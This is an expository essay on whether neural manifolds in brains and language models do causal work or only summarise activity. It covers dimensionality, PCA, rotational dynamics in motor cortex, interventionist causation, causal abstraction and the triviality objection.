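# Whether neural manifolds are computational mechanisms or descriptive summaries

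## Population activity, manifolds and the question in dispute

A neural manifold is a low-dimensional surface near which the joint activity of many neurons tends to stay. Neuroscientists have found such surfaces in many brain areas and species, but they disagree about the role the surfaces play. Some hold that the manifold is part of the computation. In their view, the circuit computes by moving activity along the surface, so an explanation that omitted the surface would miss how the behaviour is produced. Others hold that neurons and synapses do all the computing and that the manifold summarises the result, as a trend line summarises a scatter of points without causing any of them. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes both views and calls the matter "a contentious question". Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, now have a similar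 disagreement because curved shapes also appear in the activity of language models.

### State space and trajectories

The firing rates of N neurons recorded at the same moment define a point in a state space, which has one axis per neuron. As the rates change, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. In motor cortex during a reach, for instance, the trajectories tend to rotate.

The older way to display such data is to plot each neuron's firing rate against time on a separate graph. A trajectory contains the same data as these graphs, but the spatial picture suggests different measurements. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, give an example from inferotemporal cortex, a visual area concerned with objects. The direction of the vector from the origin to the current state encodes the identity of the object on the screen. Jaegle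 and colleagues found that the vector's length predicts how well the animal will remember the object later. The length reflects the summed activity of all the neurons, regardless of which objects each responds to most, and someone studying neurons one at a time would have had little reason to compute it.

The axes depend on the recording instrument. According to The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, electrodes sample a few hundred neurons and calcium imaging up to a million. The "population" in an analysis is therefore usually whatever the experimenter could record, and its borders may not match those of any working unit in the brain.

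### A ring made by three neurons

Take three neurons that respond to a direction θ, such as the direction in which an animal's head points. Neuron i fires at the rate 1 + cos(θ − θi), where θi is the direction it prefers, and the three preferred directions are 0°, 120° and 240°. (The units do not matter.)

| Direction θ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
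| 60° | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The sum is constant because the cosines of three angles spaced 120° apart cancel, so every state lies in one plane, the set of points whose coordinates add to 3. The squares of the three cosines also sum to a constant, 1.5, which puts every state at the same distance, about 1.22, from the point (1, 1, 1). The states therefore form a circle in that plane, and the activity goes round it once each time the head makes a full turn.

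The dimension of this activity can be counted in three ways. The state space has three dimensions, one per neuron. The ring lies in a plane, so its embedding dimension, the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it, is two. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, specifies the activity's position on the ring. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguished intrinsic from embedding dimension because studies had been using "dimensionality" for different quantities.

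The intrinsic and embedding dimensions can differ greatly. If neuron 1 has a second, smaller peak at 180°, the sum is no longer constant. The ring then bends out of its plane and its embedding dimension rises to three, although one angle still locates every point. Chaudhuri and colleagues found something similar in mice. They recorded head-direction cells in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and found a ring on which position tracked the direction of the head. Some of those cells have several peaks, and the ring twists through many dimensions of the state space. Jazayeri and Ostojic compare this ring to a twisted elastic band. In the hippocampus of navigating mice, Low and colleagues found a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of about three and a much larger embedding dimension. Two of the intrinsic dimensions corresponded to the animal's position on the floor.

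Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the population encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. Their reasoning about embedding starts from the common assumption that a downstream area takes a weighted sum of the activity it receives, which amounts to measuring the state along one direction. How the manifold bends then determines what such a readout can extract. They add that there is no prior reason to think higher brain areas are read out this way, and that direct evidence is lacking. The proposal is a way to form hypotheses, and a measured dimension does not confirm it.

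### What counts as a manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is any space that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Neuroscientists use the word more loosely, and their definitions lean towards different sides of the dispute. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) defines the neural manifold as the continuous set of points that population activity explores. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay defending the idea, defines it as a smooth, continuous surface whose intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons. This second definition doesn't require a low embedding dimension, so the claim that manifolds are low-dimensional is true of their intrinsic dimension but may be false of their embedding dimension.

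Perich and Narain (2025) go further in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, where they hold that a manifold describes "a meaningful biological entity", namely the collective states that are possible for a population given constraints such as its connections and the current behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden note that researchers use the word "manifold" sometimes for every state the population could ever reach and sometimes only for the states that a sample of neurons visited during a finite number of trials. A set of visited states is by definition a description of data, so a claim about which states the circuit itself can reach needs a different kind of evidence. An animal doing one simple task in a laboratory may leave most of the reachable states unvisited.

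### Principal component analysis and the flat fit

Most of the published evidence for low-dimensional activity comes from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the mean from a cloud of recorded states, then finds the direction along which the cloud has the largest variance. This direction, the first principal component, is a weighted combination of neurons. Each later component is the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. (In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.) In a three-neuron example that Ebitz and Hayden plot, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance and the first two for 93%, so a two-dimensional plot loses little. Researchers commonly report the dimension as the number of components needed to reach 80% of the variance.

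On the ring, with all directions equally frequent, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.75 and 0. PCA correctly finds the plane and reports two dimensions, each with 50% of the variance, but it does not find the ring. The plane also contains points that the activity never reaches, such as (1, 1, 1), where all three neurons fire equally, and (3, 0, 0), where only one neuron fires. Averaging two real states can produce such a point. For example, the states for 0° and 180° average to (1, 1, 1), which represents no direction. Someone who knew only the plane would count two variables instead of one and would treat many impossible states as possible.

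Nonlinear methods estimate the curved surface itself. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, list several and warn that these can fail when the surface has a complicated topology, meaning holes or loops that stretching cannot remove. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, most methods also seem to overestimate both kinds of dimension on noisy data.

PCA also ranks directions by variance alone, without measuring whether a later area responds to activity along them. A direction with little variance may be the one that affects the later area.

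### How the population became a unit of study

For much of the twentieth century, physiologists recorded one neuron at a time and explained behaviour by what single neurons responded to. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow summarised this outlook in five "dogmas". One was that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions at the level of cells. Another was that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. In *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks* (2015), Yuste traces this outlook partly to the single-neuron techniques then available.

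The alternative is about as old. Ebitz and Hayden trace it to Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that assemblies of connected cells were the units of computation, and to Apostolos Georgopoulos, whose group in the 1980s combined the activity of many motor neurons into a "population vector". In the past two decades, physiologists have become able to record many more neurons together, and a shared set of concepts has developed alongside. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (Saxena and Cunningham, 2019) gave the view its present name. The population doctrine holds that the population, not the neuron, is the basic unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden are sympathetic but see no need to discard the single-neuron level, and they describe the population doctrine as catching up with the single-neuron doctrine. The population doctrine does not settle the dispute about manifolds, because one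 can believe that populations compute and still doubt that the surface drawn through their activity explains how.

Mixed selectivity led many researchers to study populations of neurons. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts that Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term for prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations of variables. If a cell's firing rate depends on colour, shape and the current rule together, an observer can learn little about any of them from that rate alone and has to look at many cells to separate them.

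Mixing can also be useful to the circuit. For example, a stimulus might be red or green, and a square or a circle. If neuron 1 fires only for red stimuli, neuron 2 only for squares, and neuron 3 at the sum of their rates, the states for the four possible stimuli lie in a plane, and no weighted sum with a threshold can pick out red circles and green squares while rejecting the other two. If neuron 3 instead fires only for red squares, a nonlinear mixture, the four states no longer fit in a plane, and the sum "neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus twice neuron 3" equals 1 for red circles and green squares and 0 for the other two. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (2014) explains that the number of ways a linear readout can sort stimuli grows exponentially with the dimension of the code.

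This is in tension with the emphasis on low-dimensional surfaces, and the evidence is mixed. Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimension by counting how many such sortings a linear classifier could learn from prefrontal recordings, and the count fell on trials where the animal made a mistake. Ebitz and Hayden caution that noisier activity on those trials would also lower the count. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) instead reports that activity went from high-dimensional, with random nonlinear mixing, to low-dimensional and structured as the animals learned over days of training, and that the structured form then helped them apply the learned rule to new stimuli. At least in prefrontal cortex, then, dimension seems to depend on the task and on how long the animal has practised it.

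### Language models in the same terms

Chung and Abbott define a state space for artificial networks the same way as for brains, with one axis per unit. Most current language models are artificial networks of a type called transformers.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything added by the layers so far. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons make these additions. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds a transformed copy to the current position. MLP neurons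 work within one position. Each takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

The match with the brain is imperfect. The axes of the residual stream are not neurons, and a single axis seldom means much by itself. The data also differ, because a physiologist follows one population through time, whereas an interpretability researcher usually collects the vectors that one layer produces for many different texts and studies the shape they form, called the activation manifold.

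Much interpretability work has relied on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction. Early support came from word vectors in the 2010s, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The hypothesis suits an architecture whose components read activations through weighted sums and write to them by addition. Some concepts, however, lie on curves. In several language models, the days of the week form a circle, as do the months of the year. Representing the cyclic order of the days requires two directions, which serve as the cosine and sine of an angle. This is the same structure as the three-neuron ring, with different axes.

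### The shared question

Three unconnected neurons driven by the same outside signal would trace exactly the ring in the table. Three neurons whose connections pulled their activity back to the ring after any disturbance would trace it too. A recording of ordinary activity could look the same in both cases, and PCA would return the same plane. Ebitz and Hayden make a similar point about decisions. An experimenter can decode the value of an option from signals in many brain areas, but those signals may be a by-product of choosing that no other area uses.

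For both brains and language models, the question is whether the surface and its shape help explain how the system turns input into output, or whether the connections and individual units explain the output and the surface merely follows from them. In a mouse, the question is whether the circuit holds and updates a heading by keeping activity on the ring. In a language model working out which day comes three days after Friday, the question is whether the later layers use the position on the circle of weekdays, or use a few separate directions that happen to form a circle when plotted together.

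## What would make a manifold a mechanism

People who call a manifold a mechanism may be asserting any of several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next. Four claims, in rising order of strength, cover most of the dispute:

1. Low dimension: the activity stays near a surface that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.
2. Confinement: the circuit itself keeps the activity there, for instance by pulling it back after a disturbance.
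3. Position: where the activity lies on the surface determines what the population and the animal do next, whichever neurons realise that position.
4. Shape: later stages use the curved shape itself, and not just one coordinate of it.

The table of firing rates for the three-neuron ring is evidence that the activity is low-dimensional, but we can't tell from it whether the circuit confines the activity to the manifold, because neurons that merely copied an outside signal would produce the same table.

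To test the position claim, an experimenter needs two different sets of firing rates that count as the same heading. The rates (0.5, 2, 0.5) put the activity on the ring at 120°. The rates (0.75, 1.5, 0.75) put it halfway between that point and the centre, still in the direction of 120°. If the animal turns the same way in both cases, the direction accounts for the turn. But if a motor neuron fires only when neuron 2 exceeds a rate of 1.8, a description by direction alone omits a difference that affects motor output.

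The claim about shape is harder to support. An animal whose nest lies at 0° can choose between left and right using only the sine of its heading, so a later area could steer by one coordinate even though the states form a circle. To update the heading, however, the circuit has to combine both coordinates. After a turn of 60°, for example, the new cosine is 0.5 times the old cosine minus 0.87 times the old sine.

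A manifold can meet a later condition in this order without meeting every earlier one. For example, when outside input, rather than the circuit itself, confines a population's activity to a ring, position on the ring may still affect the animal's behaviour.

### A tool for reading data or a theory of the brain

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes two views that researchers often hold without stating them. On the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool that replaces the activity of thousands of neurons with a few shared patterns and removes fluctuations unique to single cells, but it shows nothing fundamental about how the brain works. On the strong principle, the circuit really is a dynamical system of a few dimensions that happens to consist of many neurons. Humphries argues that a brain would use thousands of neurons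 for five dimensions because a reliable system needs many redundant parts when neurons die, synapses fail, and spikes can only approximate a continuous signal.

Some of Humphries's evidence for the strong principle doesn't come from dimension reduction. Destroying a few neurons often leaves a circuit's dynamics intact, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A circuit's output can also stay stable while its synapses keep changing in size. But simple artificial networks with one kind of unit can produce whatever low-dimensional dynamics a modeller wants, so it is puzzling that one survey of mouse cortex found 117 types of neuron, or that a single neuron's dendrites can perform logical operations. Humphries leaves open whether such facts count against the strong principle or are questions for its adherents to research. He thinks the brain does both, and that the best evidence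 for truly low-dimensional systems comes from those that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading.

He says that low dimension is necessary but not sufficient for the strong principle, and that causal evidence requires manipulation. His example is an experiment by Briggman and colleagues on a leech ganglion, a cluster of neurons that can produce the motor pattern for either swimming or crawling. Some neurons fired very differently in the two behaviours, yet exciting or inhibiting them did not affect which behaviour occurred. The experimenters then found another neuron that contributed most to separating the two low-dimensional trajectories. Inhibiting it biased the ganglion towards swimming, and exciting it biased the ganglion towards crawling.

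This is good evidence that a population analysis can find a causally important cell that tuning alone would miss. It is weaker evidence for the position claim, because the experimenters manipulated only one neuron, and the result also fits the view that particular neurons carry out the computation. Humphries adds that stimulation can change behaviour by disturbing activity elsewhere in the brain.

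In *Two views on the cognitive brain*, Barack and Krakauer (2021) trace the disagreement to what counts as an explanation. On the view they name after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from operations that specific neurons and their connections perform on signals at the nodes of a network. On the view they name after John Hopfield, who modelled memories as attractors, cognition results from movement within representational spaces, or transformations between them. Populations of neurons implement these spaces, so the identity and wiring of particular neurons are secondary. Two neuroscientists could therefore agree on the results of every recording and perturbation and still disagree about whether they had explained anything. The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 113 David Barack and John Krakauer* (2021) describe Barack and Krakauer as favouring the population approach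 for higher cognition.

Perich and Narain's view that manifolds describe a real biological entity comes closest to confinement, but it is broader, because a ring that exists only because an outside signal drives the neurons would satisfy their definition. The essay in The Transmitter accepts the neuron as a fundamental computational unit but argues that the processes behind behaviour emerge at the level of the population, much as an article has an argument that no list of word definitions would convey. The analogy explains why one might want a population description, but it doesn't show that the manifold is the right one, since a wiring diagram also describes a whole population.

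Langdon and colleagues argue that a manifold without a circuit gives "only a descriptive model" of a computation and cannot generate testable predictions. A circuit model can predict, for example, how altering the balance of excitation and inhibition would change behaviour. They also point out that different circuits can produce nearly the same ring-shaped manifold, some through excitation between neighbouring heading cells and others through structured inhibition, so researchers cannot infer the wiring from the manifold.

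That last point is a shortcoming of the manifold for someone who wants to know the wiring, but anyone who holds the strong principle should expect it, because wiring differs between animals and drifts within one animal while the function stays the same. Humphries makes this argument. The position claim would gain support if circuits with different wiring responded alike to the same displacement along the ring. The charge that manifolds make no predictions also seems too strong once the description includes dynamics, since researchers can test whether activity returns to a ring after a push before they know the wiring. However, that prediction is of little help in deciding which synapse to cut.

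Mechanist philosophers of science are stricter about the word "mechanism". Carl Craver holds that explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how they are organised. He counts something as a part when changing it changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes it. He and David Kaplan have argued that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations. A manifold coordinate can meet this standard if it measures some organised property of the neural population that has effects, but not if it exists only in the fitting procedure.

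Lauren Ross and Dani Bassett have pointed out that neuroscientists use "mechanism" in several senses and seldom say which one they mean. This probably accounts for some of the argument over manifolds. Someone who uses the word only for parts and connections won't call a manifold a mechanism, whatever the experiments find. The four claims are more useful than the word because experiments can provide evidence for or against each claim without researchers first agreeing on what a mechanism is.

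### The interventionist test

All these positions depend on some idea of causation. Both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers mostly rely on interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without disturbing Y by any other route, would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not produce one, so the reading does not cause the storm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that interventionist explanations identify what makes a difference to an outcome, answer "what if things had been different" questions, and permit some control, at least in principle.

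It is hard to test a manifold by intervention. An experimenter can push a barometer needle without changing the air pressure, but can't move activity along a manifold without changing the neurons, because position on the manifold is a function of their firing rates. Any effect of the move is therefore also an effect of changing the neurons. Woodward answers that the requirement to leave other causes undisturbed was never meant to cover variables that are related by definition. For example, the average temperature of a gas can't change while every molecule keeps its speed, so a test of what temperature causes doesn't have to hold those speeds fixed.

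The practical solution is to compare several interventions. An experimenter can move the activity to the same new position by changing different sets of neurons, then change the neurons by a similar amount without changing the position. If the position is the cause, the first group of changes should all have the same effect and the second should have little effect. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* makes the related point that methods for controlling activity on the manifold would help test whether these models bear causally on behaviour. Most dimension reduction methods supply only snapshots, so researchers have to infer the dynamics by other means.

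### If the neurons already do all the causing

A sceptic can accept the outcome of every such experiment and still call the manifold epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the causes of behaviour but isn't one of them. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its standard form, the exclusion argument, in a debate about whether mental states have physical effects. Applied to manifolds, the argument is that the firing of the neurons, together with their synapses and inputs, is enough to cause the next state and eventually the movement. The position on the manifold is not identical to that firing, because many patterns of firing could give the same position. The position therefore doesn't cause the movement, unless every movement has two separate sufficient causes, which would be a strange coincidence.

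Kim accepted that wholes can have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, has effects on a scale that none of its pieces has. By the same reasoning, the joint state of a thousand neurons can have effects that no single neuron has. Kim's argument therefore counts against the step from the full joint state to the coarser summary, the position on the surface, but it does not support the view that single neurons are the only causes.

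The main reply is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was sufficient, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so "because it was red" is the better causal claim. Woodward has applied similar reasoning to recordings from monkeys that were planning a reach. Many different firing patterns in parietal cortex can accompany the same intended reach. If any of them would have led to the same movement, then citing the exact pattern includes detail that made no difference.

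On this reply, whether the position is a cause depends on the circuit. If the movement stays the same across all the firing patterns that share a position, the position is the proportional cause of the movement, and the individual rates are too specific. If the movement varies among those patterns, as it would with the motor neuron with a threshold of 1.8, the position is too coarse. We can't determine from the exclusion argument alone which case applies to a given circuit.

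Kim's defenders can answer that proportionality only determines which cause is worth mentioning, and that the physical work still happens at the lower level. This may not matter much for neuroscience, since both sides then expect the same experimental results. The charge of epiphenomenalism can also be made against the tuning of single neurons. Humphries describes an extreme version of the strong principle on which a neuron fires before left turns only because it contributes heavily to the trajectory that means "left".

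### Causal abstraction

Proportionality is a verbal criterion, and causal abstraction gives it a mathematical form. Take a detailed model L, such as a network of neurons, and a simpler model H, such as a rule for updating a heading. A map τ summarises each state of L as a state of H, and a second map ω pairs each intervention i on L with an intervention on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention in an agreed set,

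τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

In words, intervening on the detailed system and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening on the simple model. Mathematicians say the two operations commute.

On the ring, τ turns three firing rates into an angle, and H is the rule "add the size of the turn to the heading". Suppose an experimenter forces the rates to (0.5, 2, 0.5), which τ maps to 120°, and the animal then turns by 60°. If the circuit works as a heading system should, the rates become (0, 1.5, 1.5), which τ maps to 180°. This matches the result of applying H directly, since 120° plus 60° is 180°. If the agreed set of interventions includes states off the ring, the two results must also match when the experimenter forces the rates to (0.75, 1.5, 0.75), which τ also maps to 120°. The choice of interventions is therefore part of the claim, because a manifold may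 meet this condition only for changes that stay on it. In large networks with low-rank connectivity, a few coordinates are known to meet the condition.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs match or both differ, rather than one of each. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In a small network built by hand, two neurons hold the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. Both neurons are zero only if the inputs are the same, so together they correspond to the variable "first pair matches".

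In a trained network, by contrast, researchers could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but they found directions that did when they rotated the axes of the layer's state space. Each variable was a direction spread over many neurons, like a coordinate on a flat manifold in a brain. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that matching effects under intervention do not show where the detailed system represents each variable of the simple one. Locating the variables requires explicitly assigning parts of the detailed system to them.

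The simple model can be a graph instead of a surface. *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling* represents the neuronal manifold of *C. elegans* as a directed graph. Its nodes are states such as sustained reversal, turning and slowing, and its arrows show which state follows which. In one worm, both the manifold and the graph showed two main cycles, although the graph has no curvature or distances. If interventions on such a graph predicted the worm's behaviour as well as interventions on the surface did, there would be little reason to think that the surface's shape mattered, though position would still matter in a coarse sense.

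### The triviality objection

The commuting condition has a serious gap because it places no limit on how complicated τ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always leave different hidden states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. The result holds because the map can do the computation credited to the network. If each input leaves its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can relabel those states one by one, like entries in a lookup table, until every intervention gives the output the algorithm requires.

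Sutter and colleagues had language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They trained nonlinear maps so that swapping this variable between sentences would change the model's answer as the algorithm predicts. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, maps for a small random network exceeded 80%.

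Hilary Putnam and John Searle claimed decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. The usual response was to require that the object's causal structure match the computation's. The 2025 theorem shows that this requirement is not enough by itself, because interventions define the causal structure and the map determines what counts as an intervention on a variable.

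One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues say their theorem then no longer applies, and in their largest language model the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability did. But this restriction assumes that the system encodes its variables linearly, which is partly what is in dispute when the manifold is curved. For example, an angle on a ring is not a linear function of firing rates, although its sine and cosine are.

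Linear maps can also appear to find variables that a model does not have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A third direction lies halfway between these two, at 45° to each. Copying the value along this third direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man transfers half of the difference in gender to the verb direction, which pushes the verb towards the plural. Gender therefore appears to control verb number, although the gender neuron affects nothing else in the model. The paper reports finding such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible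 than rotations.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that a system can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining its behaviour. Researchers want to predict what a system will do on inputs that nobody has tried, or after further learning. For example, a child who really compares the two comparisons should cope when arrows replace the faces in one of the pairs. A lookup table gives no basis for such a prediction. The experiments in the 2025 paper partly support this reply, because the nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so success on held-out data is convincing only if the new cases differ substantially from the old ones.

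Geiger and colleagues also stress that the required maps were hard to find, and accuracy for one of the algorithms never rose above about 50%. The low accuracy is weaker support than it seems, because Sutter and colleagues attribute it to the limited capacity of their map, and a larger map might have succeeded.

Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the results of interventions, so the maps could learn to produce the desired results. A neuroscientist can avoid this problem by fitting a manifold to undisturbed recordings, then keeping the fit unchanged when perturbing the circuit. The fitted coordinates may still mix a direction that has effects with one that only correlates with it, as in the gender example. To separate the two, the experimenter has to push the activity along each direction individually.

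## How low-dimensional structure can appear without doing any work

Suppose one hundred neurons all copy the same signal, so that at every moment they fire at the same rate, and a muscle responds only to neuron 1. The neurons' activity moves along a single line in state space, and PCA correctly finds one dimension that accounts for 100% of the variance. Position on this line also perfectly predicts the muscle's input.

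A push of length 1 along the line raises every neuron's rate by 0.1, because the squares of a hundred changes of 0.1 add up to 1. The muscle's input also rises by 0.1. Of the pushes of length 1 at right angles to the line, the one that affects the muscle most raises neuron 1's rate by about 0.995 and lowers every other neuron's rate by about 0.01, which leaves the average rate unchanged. This push raises the muscle's input by about 0.995, nearly ten times as much as the first, although PCA found no variance in this direction.

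If the muscle instead added up all hundred rates with a weight of 0.1 each, a push of length 1 along the line would raise its input by 1, and no push at right angles to the line would affect it. PCA would give the same result in both cases because the recordings would be the same. Variance therefore does not reveal the readout direction, the direction along which activity affects a later stage.

A better statistical model of the recordings would not reveal which neurons affect the muscle. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* expresses the two views of manifolds as equations. On the descriptive view, z = Gx, where x is the list of firing rates and z is a shorter list of coordinates computed from them. On the generative view, x = Fz + noise, so the coordinates generate the firing rates. Both equations fit the hundred neurons exactly, with z as the shared signal and no noise, even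 though 99 of the neurons have no effect on the muscle.

### Rotations in motor cortex

The best-known dispute about such structure concerns motor cortex. Physiologists had long looked there for neurons whose firing rates represent the direction or speed of the hand. In 2012, *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, by Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, proposed that motor cortex is instead a dynamical system, in which the current activity largely determines how the activity changes next. In the experiments, monkeys prepared a reach, waited for a cue, and then reached along a straight or curved path. Each data set covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach.

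To look for rotations, they developed a method called jPCA. It first averages each neuron's rate over repeated trials, then subtracts the neuron's mean over all kinds of reach at each moment, so that only differences between reaches remain. PCA then reduces the data to six components. Finally, jPCA fits the rule

dx/dt = Mx,

where x is the six-number state and M is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions, under such a rule, the first coordinate changes at the rate −ω times the second, and the second at the rate ω times the first. The change is always at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at a speed set by ω. In six dimensions the rule gives up to three planes of rotation, and the researchers plot the activity in the fastest.

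In this plane the state rotated in the same direction for all kinds of reach, even reaches in opposite directions. The activity during preparation set the starting point of each rotation. The plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations together accounted for 50–70%. Neither simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity nor the monkeys' recorded muscle activity produced consistent rotations.

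Churchland and colleagues also showed that adding two rotations of fixed frequency could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This makes it plausible that the cortex builds muscle commands out of rotations, but it is weak evidence that it does, because they could refit the size and starting phase of both rotations for every kind of reach. They left open whether the circuit that generates the rotations lies within motor cortex or includes loops through the spinal cord and deeper brain structures.

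### Sequences, smoothness and feedback

Two neurons are enough to produce a rotation. If one neuron's firing rate follows a sine wave and the other's follows a cosine, one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, and plotting the two rates against each other gives a circle. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, suspected that the motor cortex data contained similar delays across many neurons. They sorted 218 neurons from one of the monkeys by when each fired most. Activity passed through the population as a wave, in roughly the same order across the 108 kinds of reach. When they averaged the early, middle and late neurons separately and plotted the three averages against each other, they got curved paths much like those from jPCA.

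They then simulated 218 neurons that resembled motor cortex only in that they fired one after another. Each neuron had a single bump of activity, with a random height for each kind of reach. At first jPCA returned noise, because subtracting the mean over reaches had removed most of the activity the reaches shared. When the researchers delayed the whole sequence on half of the reaches, jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons fired at the same time, it returned no circles, even with the delays.

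Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the real recordings into a figure of eight, and the fit carried over to kinds of reach that they had left out. They argue that the circle should not be called a mechanism, since nobody would call the figure of eight one. The comparison is not quite fair to jPCA, because their regression was given the target curve and could weight all 218 neurons freely, whereas jPCA works within six components and has to find one rule that uses the current state to predict how it will change.

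The result about sequences is more damaging because a rotating dynamical system is not the only thing that makes neurons peak in sequence. A chain of processing stages does too, as does a common input that reaches some neurons later than others. Rotations in motor cortex are therefore not good evidence for a dynamical system there, though they are compatible with one. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) likewise attributes the rotations to waves of activity that travel through the population.

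PCA can also produce oscillations that are not in the data, as Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023. Suppose that the firing rates of many neurons drift slowly and at random, with no rhythm. Their rates at nearby moments will be similar, and the similarity will depend only on how far apart the moments are. Plotted over time, the principal components of such data are approximately sine and cosine waves, because these are the eigenvectors of any covariance matrix that depends only on the gap between moments. If the data repeat in a cycle, the waves come in pairs with the same frequency and variance, and plotting one wave in a pair against the other gives a perfect circle. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that dimension reduction optimises particular statistical features of the data, which may not lead to the right explanation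 even when the result looks simple.

A third source of rotations is the arm. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained artificial networks to move a simulated two-joint, six-muscle arm. The networks received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50 ms delay. One task was to bring the arm back after a push, and another was to reach for a target. Some networks had recurrent connections between units within a layer. Others had none, so their activity could change only when their input changed.

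Both kinds of network learned the tasks, and activity in both rotated. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the activity's rate of change that the rotation rule captured.

| Activity | Task | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | Return after a push | 0.55 |
| Network without them | Return after a push | 0.43 |
| Network with recurrent connections | Reach | 0.70 |
| Network without them | Reach | 0.46 |
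| Monkey motor cortex | Return after a push | 0.41 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | Return after a push | 0.49 |

In the networks without recurrent connections, the rotations came from the moving arm. A joint's velocity changes before its position does, as with a pendulum, so plotting one against the other gives a loop. When the networks had to follow a target moving at constant speed, which disrupts this relation, R² fell to 0.13 in both kinds of network. The rotations in the monkeys' somatosensory and parietal areas, which process feedback from the body, also fit this explanation.

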